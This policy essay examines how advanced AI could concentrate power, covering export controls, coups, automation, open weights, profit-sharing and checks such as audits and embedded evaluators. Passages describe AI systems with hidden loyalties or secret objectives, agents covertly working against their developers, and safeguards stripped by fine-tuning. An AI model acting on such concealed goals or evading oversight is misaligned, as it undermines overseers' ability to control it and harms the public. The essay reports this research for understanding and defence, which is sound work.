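In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

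On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA therefore got some of the secrecy it wanted but, as far as the public knows, not the halt.

Here the companies had something the government could not simply order from another supplier, and they could publish future discoveries or keep them to themselves. The NSA has no general power to forbid private research, but the companies had seen in June how quickly another part of the government could act. The NSA can also offer help that few others can, such as judging which weaknesses endanger military systems.

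In a precedent from the 1970s, IBM designed the encryption system that became an American standard, and its researchers discovered a powerful way to attack such systems. The NSA already knew the method, and IBM kept it secret after talking to the agency. Academic researchers published it only around 1990. Such a secret would probably not last as long now, because a rival could use its own model to make the same discovery within months.

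The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). A pause would also delay work on replacements for weak codes, but a short one could be worthwhile if banks and governments needed a few months to repair their systems before attackers learned of a flaw.

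### Countries without a frontier developer

The June order cut off foreign customers, including allied governments, on a Friday evening without notice. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. When the government began to relax the controls, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the US government could cut off foreigners next time without angering American customers, and would have less reason to restore access quickly.

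A government can reduce this risk by downloading an open-weight model and running it on computers it controls, because no foreign government or company can then recall the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models work only at the right chokepoints. However, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and running them at scale usually requires chips designed by American companies. The government would still depend on China for the next model and on the United States for more chips.

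American chip controls can make the Chinese alternative worse. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to rent Nvidia chips they could not import. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

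That would matter to a country relying on Moonshot's models. Suppose each new model is four months behind the best closed one at release and stays in use until the next major release. Just before each upgrade, the country would be ten months behind if releases were six months apart, or 16 months behind if they were a year apart. It could narrow the gap with minor updates or by switching between Chinese developers, unless the chip rule slowed all of them.

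*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed its own export restrictions, covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China would therefore have little power over open-weight models that a country already has, but could delay or refuse the export of some future ones. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

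Competition between the United States and China limits how hard either can press its customers. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warns that American restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. A threat to withdraw a model is most effective the first time, before customers have prepared an alternative. After June, a foreign bank or ministry has strong reason to test a second supplier.

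Some countries without a frontier developer also have leverage. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan is home to TSMC, and South Korea is home to two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. The European Union can exclude companies from its rich market or set conditions for selling there. But a country that cut off chips or machines would hurt its own exporters, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. Countries with neither a vital supplier nor a large market have little to bargain with except money, land and electricity.

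### Capability, law and force

These disputes may show that private companies now hold capabilities that even powerful states lack, but those capabilities give the companies leverage only if they can afford to withhold them. The cryptography case is the best evidence of the gap in capabilities, since the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies. The Pentagon also had to choose among private models rather than build an equal one itself. However, developers need sales to pay for compute, so a long refusal to supply customers would hurt the developers first.

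The other interpretation is that governments still have more bargaining power than developers, and the June withdrawal is good evidence for it. One department got the most capable public model taken off the market within hours by sending a letter. Most of the world's AI data centres are also in the United States, and companies cannot move them out of reach of its courts and police. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that once companies need approval to earn revenue from a model, an administration can demand concessions that have little to do with safety.

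The evidence suggests that governments can stop a model more easily than they can obtain one. The US government blocked Fable 5 easily, but it could not make Anthropic accept its military terms, and it has not carried out its reported threat to use the Defense Production Act. If officials seized a data centre and a model's weights, they could run that model, but they would need skilled and willing staff to build a better one. This need for staff protects developers, but the protection will weaken as AI does more of the research.

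This stronger bargaining position belongs mainly to the United States and China, each over the developers in its own territory. Most other governments can restrict what a foreign developer sells to their citizens, but they cannot stop it from training a model or force it to supply one.

Both readings assume that governments and developers want different things. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that the June order could instead strengthen both the White House and the industry. A cooperating developer may get faster approval, public contracts and early knowledge of the rules, while an administration may get first access to the newest models and a say in who uses them. The AI Now Institute notes that only participating technology companies know the framework's details, so newcomers and the public cannot check whether it treats everyone equally.

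The Center for American Progress describes two possible abuses. An administration could secretly let its own party use a new model before an election while denying it to the opposition, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. Amazon's role in June shows how one company can prompt official action against another. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells competing models, though it may only have reported a danger it had found.

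For now, the government and the developers are in conflict too often to be accurately described as one combined power. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both leading developers, and the administration rejected the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. These conflicts give courts, journalists and rival companies a chance to learn what each side is doing. A private deal that satisfied both sides would remove much of that scrutiny, even if neither had coerced the other.

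## Arguments that control of highly capable AI could bring extreme power

AI developers' leverage is limited today because customers can switch to a rival, governments can forbid sales, and employees can leave. Some researchers fear that much more capable systems would remove those limits for whoever controlled them. They call the possible result extreme power concentration, in which a very small group makes nearly all important decisions without effective checks.

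Definitions of extreme power concentration differ slightly. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions: AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance.

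A dictatorship in one country would meet neither definition, because most of the world's people would live outside it. Today's AI developers are much further from meeting either one. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, and no country earns more than about a quarter.

### The argument in four steps

Most versions of the argument have the same structure:

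1. Rulers and owners depend on many other people, who can refuse orders, strike, resign or vote them out.
2. AI will become able to do most of the work for which rulers and owners need those people.
3. A few people will control the most capable AI systems.
4. Laws, elections, rival powers and public resistance will then fail to stop those few from gaining lasting control.

The claim about dependence describes the past and present, and history supports it well. The other three are forecasts.

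Nobody knows when AI will be able to replace most labour. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but put the 50 percent date for automating all occupations at 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap must come largely from their wording. The survey was also done in 2023, before AI models could carry out long software projects alone. But the argument would hold even if AI replaced only the people whose refusal now matters, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.

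The forecast that a few people will control the best systems has more evidence behind it, since two companies already receive most of the revenue from AI models and a few founders or a small body control each leading American developer. That may not still be true when AI can replace soldiers and officials. Whether existing checks would fail is the hardest step to judge, because no society has faced anything similar.

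Small disagreements about each forecast compound into larger ones about the whole sequence. Someone who gives each of the three forecasts a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole sequence a 12.5 percent chance. At 80 percent each, the chance of the whole sequence would be 51 percent.

### Seizing institutions

Anyone who tries to take over a government needs other people to obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. When a Chinese general would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the leadership sent other units. But a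 leader who needs willing soldiers may not find enough of them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI systems could fight, keep order and run ministries, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only that leader. The paper also warns about exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government could have AI far better than anyone else's and use it for work that once required a large and partly unwilling staff. It adds that AI systems could have hidden loyalties to a person or small group.

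A head of state is better placed than a company to use AI to seize power, because the armed forces already answer to the government. 80,000 Hours gives the example of military AI trained to be loyal to an official instead of to the law. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that one person or a handful of people could operate an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. He thinks AI could be used to get around democracies' rules against turning the army on their own citizens, because so few people would have to take part.

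There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup could happen soon. Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, and armed forces usually buy and test new weapons slowly. An army also needs people to guard bases, repair vehicles and deliver fuel, and any of them can refuse to help. Drones that fly themselves would therefore reduce a coup's dependence on people's cooperation but not end it. 80,000 Hours replies that a war or an arms race could push governments to automate in a hurry. It adds that a coup might not require a fully automated military, because small forces have seized power before by persuading the rest of the army to stand aside.

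Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude a warning shot. The dispute shows that a government may object when a supplier limits what military AI can do. But the Pentagon asked for lawful uses only, and nothing in the public record suggests that it was planning to misuse Claude domestically. Anthropic's refusal resembled an officer's refusal to follow an order, though an officer answers to military law and Anthropic answers mainly to its owners. If soldiers' consciences matter less in future, developers may have more influence through the terms they write into contracts and models, which is also a form of private power.

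### Companies without armies

A developer that wanted to take over a country would have to overcome the state's soldiers, police and courts. The state can stop the developer's sales with a letter, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, and it can find the developer's data centres and cut off their electricity.

Amodei names AI companies as a risk, though he admits that this is awkward for the head of one. He places them after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. The companies own or rent enormous computing power, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so many of the steps towards an AI dictatorship would be illegal for them, or at least highly suspicious.

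Amodei has an interest in ranking China first, because the chip controls he recommends would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He has much less to gain from telling the public to watch companies like his own, so that part of the warning deserves more weight. His reasons for placing companies last depend on governments noticing what the companies do, which would be harder if officials relied on those companies for expertise and for the AI used to investigate them.

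In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full charge of AI. He cites the East India Company, which took on many functions of a state. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of some 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The example only partly supports his warning. The company acted under a royal charter and conquered territory thousands of miles from London, and the British government took over its rule of India in 1858. A modern developer is watched much more closely, but it could need far fewer soldiers.

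The greater danger may be an alliance between a president and an AI developer. A president who wanted to ignore the courts would need capable AI, and a developer could supply it in exchange for favours it needed from the president, without either having to defeat the other first.

### Wealth and the need for workers

Automation can also concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. 80,000 Hours expects that when machines replace workers, much of the income once paid as wages will go to owners of capital. Ownership is already very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of American households hold nearly 90% of household-owned shares.

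The gains from automation may go to the owners of companies that use AI rather than the owners of AI developers. Suppose a company pays staff $10 million a year for work that AI can do for $1 million. If the company has little competition, its shareholders keep the $9 million saving. If its rivals save the same amount and cut their prices, customers get most of the saving. The developer gets it only by charging much more than $1 million, which is difficult if another model is nearly as good. Automation could therefore hurt workers badly without making anyone at a frontier developer exceptionally powerful.

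Some economists expect people to keep useful jobs even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. It can make sense to leave a task to a less capable worker if the better one has more valuable things to do. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times as productive as people, even small costs of dealing with them could outweigh the benefit of hiring them, and wages could be very low. People could also keep their jobs but have little leverage. If AI can do a clerk's daily work for $2, a strike by clerks demanding $100 a day would cost their employer very little.

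Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society but expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, however quickly capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Electricity is a precedent for slow adaptation. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied half of the mechanical power in American factories only around 1920, because owners had to redesign the factories to benefit from them.

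Amodei agrees that adoption will take years in some places, but thinks this will only delay AI's effects, because new companies can build around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones. He predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Such predictions are hard to test, and his company profits if businesses believe they must adopt AI quickly.

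Slow adoption of AI is a strong objection to the idea that workers across the economy will soon lose their leverage, but it does much less to rule out a coup, which might require automating only the armed forces and a few ministries.

### The fall in labour's share of income

American workers' share of income has reached a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers businesses outside farming, using official data that go back to 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole country's income. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so they can't be compared to show a change between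 quarters.

AI can't have caused most of the long decline in U.S. workers' share of national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. At least nine of the 13.4 points lost since 1960 were therefore lost before the current AI boom. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarises a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who dated the start of the sustained fall to 2001.

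Economists have several other explanations. Companies moved manufacturing abroad, unions lost members, and older kinds of automation replaced workers. David Autor and co-authors argued in 2020 that sales had shifted towards very productive "superstar" companies, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages.

AI could still have contributed to the latest drop in labour's share of income, but the evidence is thin. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, investment and tighter cost control after companies overhired following the pandemic (interviewed in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Output grew 1.7 percent in the second quarter with only 0.3 percent more hours of work, while pay rose 2.6 percent and at best barely kept up with inflation.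 Daco thinks labour's share could fall below 50 percent on the official measure.

He also notes that a few companies captured the first gains from the internet in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread and wages rose. He says the same could happen with AI, but does not guarantee it.

Frontier developers are too small to have taken much of the income that workers lost. One percentage point of US national income is more than $300 billion a year. At the latest estimates, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about half that in revenue, some of it from abroad, and they have spent heavily to get it. The falling labour share is good evidence that income can shift from workers to owners for decades without reversing, but it does little to show that AI developers are already taking over the economy.

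### States that no longer need their citizens

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies invest in people largely because they need them. Healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing them. The change would be large even for a rich democracy, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

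Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied data going back to 1800, reported in 2011 that relying more on oil and minerals had not made countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began helping dictators stay in power in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry and started keeping most of the profit. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on democracy will depend heavily on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives and on who collects it.

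Retired people also show that a group can lose economic leverage and keep its political influence. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. But workers, officials and soldiers still make elections count in those countries, so retirees are weak evidence of what would happen if almost nobody could withhold anything the government needed.

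*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human participation. It adds that competition would push each of them to replace people with AI, even if nobody planned to seize power. A company that kept its human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a government that restrained its companies might fall behind its neighbours.

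This last argument doesn't necessarily imply that a few people would end up in charge. An owner who lets AI make every important decision to avoid losing to faster rivals may be rich without controlling much. The argument therefore better supports the claim that most people could lose influence than the claim that a small group would gain it.

People with great fortunes can also influence governments directly. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2 percent of US annual output, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had passed that sum by January 2026 with about $700 billion. A thousandth of Musk's fortune would be almost nine times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms. Amodei warns of trillion-dollar fortunes, assuming that AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application makers take in about $3 trillion a year.

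Spending has not reliably produced political results so far, as the AI industry's losses in the midterms showed. But those losses depended on people being free to vote against the candidates and projects the industry supported.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor could in theory become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else. 80,000 Hours calls this outgrowing the world. Suppose that one company or country produces 1 percent of world output and grows by 50 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is:

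ratio = (1/99) × (1.50/1.03)ᵗ

The actor produces half of the world's output after about 12.2 years and 99 percent after another 12.2 years. Other growth rates give very different results.

| Actor's annual growth | Everyone else's annual growth | Years from 1 percent to half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 12 |
| 50 percent | 30 percent | 32 |
| 20 percent | 3 percent | 30 |
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 70 |

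No large economy has ever grown by 50 percent a year for long. China grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, and people considered that extraordinary. Amodei, who is unusually optimistic about growth, suggests that powerful AI might allow 10 to 20 percent a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than 50 percent, but it started from almost nothing, and the company took customers from other companies and paid much of that revenue to suppliers. Its annual revenue is less than 0.1 percent of world output.

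Growth at that rate would soon run into physical limits. The actor in the example would have to double its output every 20 or 21 months and produce about 130 times as much after 12 years. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the actor's output would rise from $1.2 trillion, or 1% of the total, to about $156 trillion. A new American power plant typically waits five years for a grid connection, and the actor's output would have to grow more than sevenfold in that time. AI could design better factories and eventually run robots that build them, but the actor would still need land, minerals and energy that other people own.

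If the actor had to trade with those owners, they would also share in its growth. If this trade made everyone else grow by 30 percent a year, the actor would need 32 years instead of 12 to reach half. Governments could also tax the actor, leaving it less to reinvest.

Rival developers are another obstacle. The actor would have to keep better AI to itself for more than a decade, and the best closed models now lead open-weight ones by only about four months. The research feedback loop could widen that gap, but the lead would have to last through many generations of models. 80,000 Hours accepts that such complications make outgrowing the world less likely, but still thinks a well-coordinated effort could succeed if one actor had privileged access to the best AI. It also suggests that the leader might claim vast resources in space, though it admits that nobody knows whether arriving first would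 give lasting control.

### Control of information and advice

People can resist a loss of power only if they understand what is happening and can act together. 80,000 Hours lists several ways AI might prevent this. Developers and governments could keep their best systems secret, events could move too fast for people to follow without AI, and the AI they asked for advice could favour the company that built it. A powerful group could also use AI to lobby each legislator individually.

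Experiments support part of this concern. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some were given an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their writing and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted towards that side.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published in 2025, in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. But the participants were paid to take part, while voters outside the experiment can end the conversation whenever they like and may soon hear the opposing case from someone else.

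In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A slight bias in advice about taxes or candidates would be much harder to spot, because each answer could look reasonable and the bias would show up only when someone compared thousands of answers.

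Competition offers some protection here. A person who distrusts ChatGPT can ask Claude or DeepSeek, and journalists can put the same questions to all of them. The protection is weaker if the companies share an interest, such as weaker regulation, because all their models might then lean the same way. It is also weaker for people who let one personal agent choose what they read and buy.

Amodei expects future models that interact with a user for years to be capable of "essentially brainwashing" many people. The experiments so far are far from supporting that, since they measured small changes of opinion, mostly after one conversation. Nobody knows how much further persuasion can go. 80,000 Hours doubts that control of information would produce extreme power by itself. It finds it more plausible that such control would stop people from reacting in time to a coup or a growing concentration of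 wealth.

### Rivals, citizens and the question of permanence

If there were several strong developers, it would be difficult for any one to dominate the others, and states have nuclear weapons to deter attack. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with much better AI, because that country might find ways to disable the weapons or gain control through surveillance and propaganda without starting a war. He thinks defending against hostile AI would require similarly powerful AI, so a balance between rivals is essential.

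But a balance between rivals does not necessarily protect everyone else. Amodei describes a world like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where a few powers cannot conquer one another but each represses its own people. Competition between developers is a much better safeguard against a single ruler than against ordinary people losing their leverage.

AI could also give citizens more power. It can explain a bill, help someone challenge an official decision, or search public records for corruption. 80,000 Hours suggests it might make governments more transparent and let people take part in decisions more directly. With open-weight models, people can do some of this without any company's permission.

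Groups with equally good models can still have unequal power, because some can run far more copies than others. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A campaign group with a thousand of them could run the same model, but OpenAI could run about 1,700 times as many copies. This difference matters less for exposing a secret contract, which may take only one good analysis, than for defending every computer network in a country, which takes a great many copies working at once.

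Power concentrated through AI might last longer than earlier concentrations of power. Rulers have always needed generals, officials or rich supporters who could turn against them, and Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace those people. When a dictator dies, successors often change course, but AI systems could keep following the dictator's instructions. If machines did the work and the fighting, a general strike would not stop either.

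This requires AI that stays reliably obedient for decades, even as its owners replace it with newer versions. 80,000 Hours notes that people may hesitate to seize power with AI if they think it could turn on them. This deterrent will weaken as developers get better at making AI do what its controllers want.

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful now. Generals, judges, billionaires and the heads of rival developers all have reasons to stop one group from getting too far ahead, and they still have the means. But each might be tempted to join the leading group early in exchange for a share of the power, as politicians and business owners have often done when a new ruler looked likely to win.

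## Whether to restrict advanced AI to a few or spread it, and proposed checks

Spreading advanced AI more widely could reduce any danger from a few people controlling it, but it would also give more people models that can help them attack computer networks or make weapons. A policy that reduces one of these dangers can easily increase the other.

### The trade-off

The case for restriction is strongest for harms that one developer can cause alone. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of letting a very dangerous model escape through theft, accident or careless release. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* developers does so is:

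1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 6 percent a year for three developers and 33 percent for twenty. Inspectors can also learn much more about each company when there are three rather than twenty, and a developer with no close rival has less reason to cut its safety tests short. Konwinski opposes centralisation but accepts that it can seem reasonable to anyone who takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

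The case for spreading advanced AI is strongest for harms that require dominance, such as an illegitimate seizure of power. Suppose each person who controls a leading developer has a 10 percent chance of being willing to attempt one. The chance of an attempt would be 10 percent with a sole controller, but 0.1 percent if three equally strong controllers all had to agree and each decided independently. Real controllers would influence one another, so the true reduction would be smaller.

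Some people would object to a dominant developer even if it never abused its position. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. In his view, people who depend on a kind master are still unfree, because the master could change his mind and they could not stop him.

Konwinski also thinks technology becomes safer when it is spread widely, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He points out that the internet's protocols stayed open even though telecoms and computing companies had strong incentives to close them. That precedent supports open research better than it supports releasing every model, because a dangerous model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, whereas engineers can correct a flawed protocol.

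Whether to restrict advanced AI depends in large part on whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. Software companies can use a new model to find and repair their own flaws if they get it early enough. Defence against a new pathogen is slower, since a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. The argument for restriction is much stronger for biological weapons than for programming, and weaker still for most office work.

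This supports a middle position of widening access to general abilities while restricting the riskiest uses. Anthropic's split between the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 follows this approach. The main weakness is that Anthropic decides who gets approval. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals, which would keep the restriction without leaving approval to the seller's discretion.

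Restrictions on closed models also become less effective as open-weight models catch up. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Unless open-weight developers hold back too, restricting the leaders' models leaves a few months to repair software and prepare other defences.

### Public compute and a research commons

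Governments can reduce the hyperscalers' control over compute by building data centres and letting researchers and startups use them. The United States has run a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, since 2024. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which would be large enough for serious training runs.

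Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He concedes it would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook. A commons on that scale could check companies' claims and train independent experts. It would be less useful to a business looking for another supplier of frontier models, and it could fail even at research if officials split the compute among hundreds of projects too small to matter.

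### Open weights

An open-weight model limits its developer's power to raise prices or cut customers off, because customers can run the model elsewhere. The American policy debate has centred on marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the weights than with closed models and other available tools. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. That judgement was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is a poor guide to models that can find thousands of serious software flaws.

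Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2025 by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method would probably work less well for hacking, because hacking knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

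Developers could also delay releasing weights until defenders have used a closed version for several months. Customers would still get a fallback, but later. If only American developers had to wait, however, users could switch to Chinese models, and the United States would lose influence without preventing anyone from getting the capability.

### Rights to switch, and separating cloud from models

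A right to switch suppliers makes customers less dependent on their current one. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to competitors, and it is due to ban switching charges in January 2027. Gahntz considers interoperability and lower cloud switching costs useful in most or all of his four market scenarios, along with strategic public procurement and conditions on public AI spending. A similar rule for personal AI agents could let users take their preferences and records of past tasks to a new agent.

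Such rights can't improve the second-best model. In the earlier example of a software company, the developer kept $24 million of leverage even when the company could switch immediately, because the company would earn less with the other model.

A more drastic proposal would bar large cloud companies from owning model developers, so that they would have no model of their own to favour. No country has done this, but a 1906 American law barred railroads from carrying most goods across state lines if they had produced the goods themselves. Before the law, railroads that owned coal mines could deny other mines the wagons they needed. The Supreme Court greatly weakened the law in 1909 by ruling that railroads could still own shares in coal companies.

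An AI version with the same gap would leave Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic untouched. A version without the gap would deprive Anthropic of some of the investors that let it grow and force Google DeepMind to rent its compute. Those drawbacks are hard to justify while there is little sign of cloud companies refusing compute to rivals, though competition authorities could reconsider if that changed.

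### Sharing the profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed sharing wealth through a "windfall clause", a company's advance promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a company with $2.4 trillion in annual profit would owe about $251 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing today, since even their revenues are below the $120 billion in profit at which payments begin.

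A public fund could instead own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens, much as Alaska's Permanent Fund invests oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. The OpenAI Foundation already holds about 26 percent of OpenAI for charitable purposes. The US government showed that it is willing to own shares in technology companies when it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

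These schemes spread money without necessarily spreading control. A government that relied on a developer's dividends would profit from the developer's dominance and might hesitate to regulate it. Companies can also abandon voluntary promises, as OpenAI did when it removed the caps on its investors' returns. A tax would be more secure because a company could not withdraw from it, although one with enough political influence could get it repealed.

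### Rules for models and checks on internal use

Published rules for model behaviour could make it harder for whoever controls an AI system to use it as an obedient workforce. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If the training works, an executive planning something illegal would face some of the resistance that human staff can offer. But the constitution does not fully cover some specialised models, and Anthropic can rewrite it or retrain the model.

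Someone therefore has to check how the company trains its models. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. 80,000 Hours considers such audits and internal information security among the more tractable defences. Good internal security would make it harder for one insider to give a model a secret loyalty. But 80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority could remove these protections once they became inconvenient.

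A developer also gains power from having models that nobody outside the company can use, and monitoring internal use is a check on that power. A developer could log what its staff and agents do with its best models, require two people to approve sensitive uses, and let someone outside management inspect the logs. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

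For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with the companies' consent. It had access to each company's most capable internal models and looked for agents acting against their developers' wishes. Detecting an executive who uses obedient agents for a bad purpose would require different checks, which would fail if the executive could exempt his own work from the logs.

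### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can reduce secrecy by telling the public things a company would not. Tests just before launch come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, which happened much earlier in development. In September, Amodei promised outside assessors "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

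Anthropic gave a METR team such access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, a safety organisation; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication, under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table adds details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

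| Assessor and company | Team or period | Subject | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
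| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; the quality of its monitors | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | Models' inner workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

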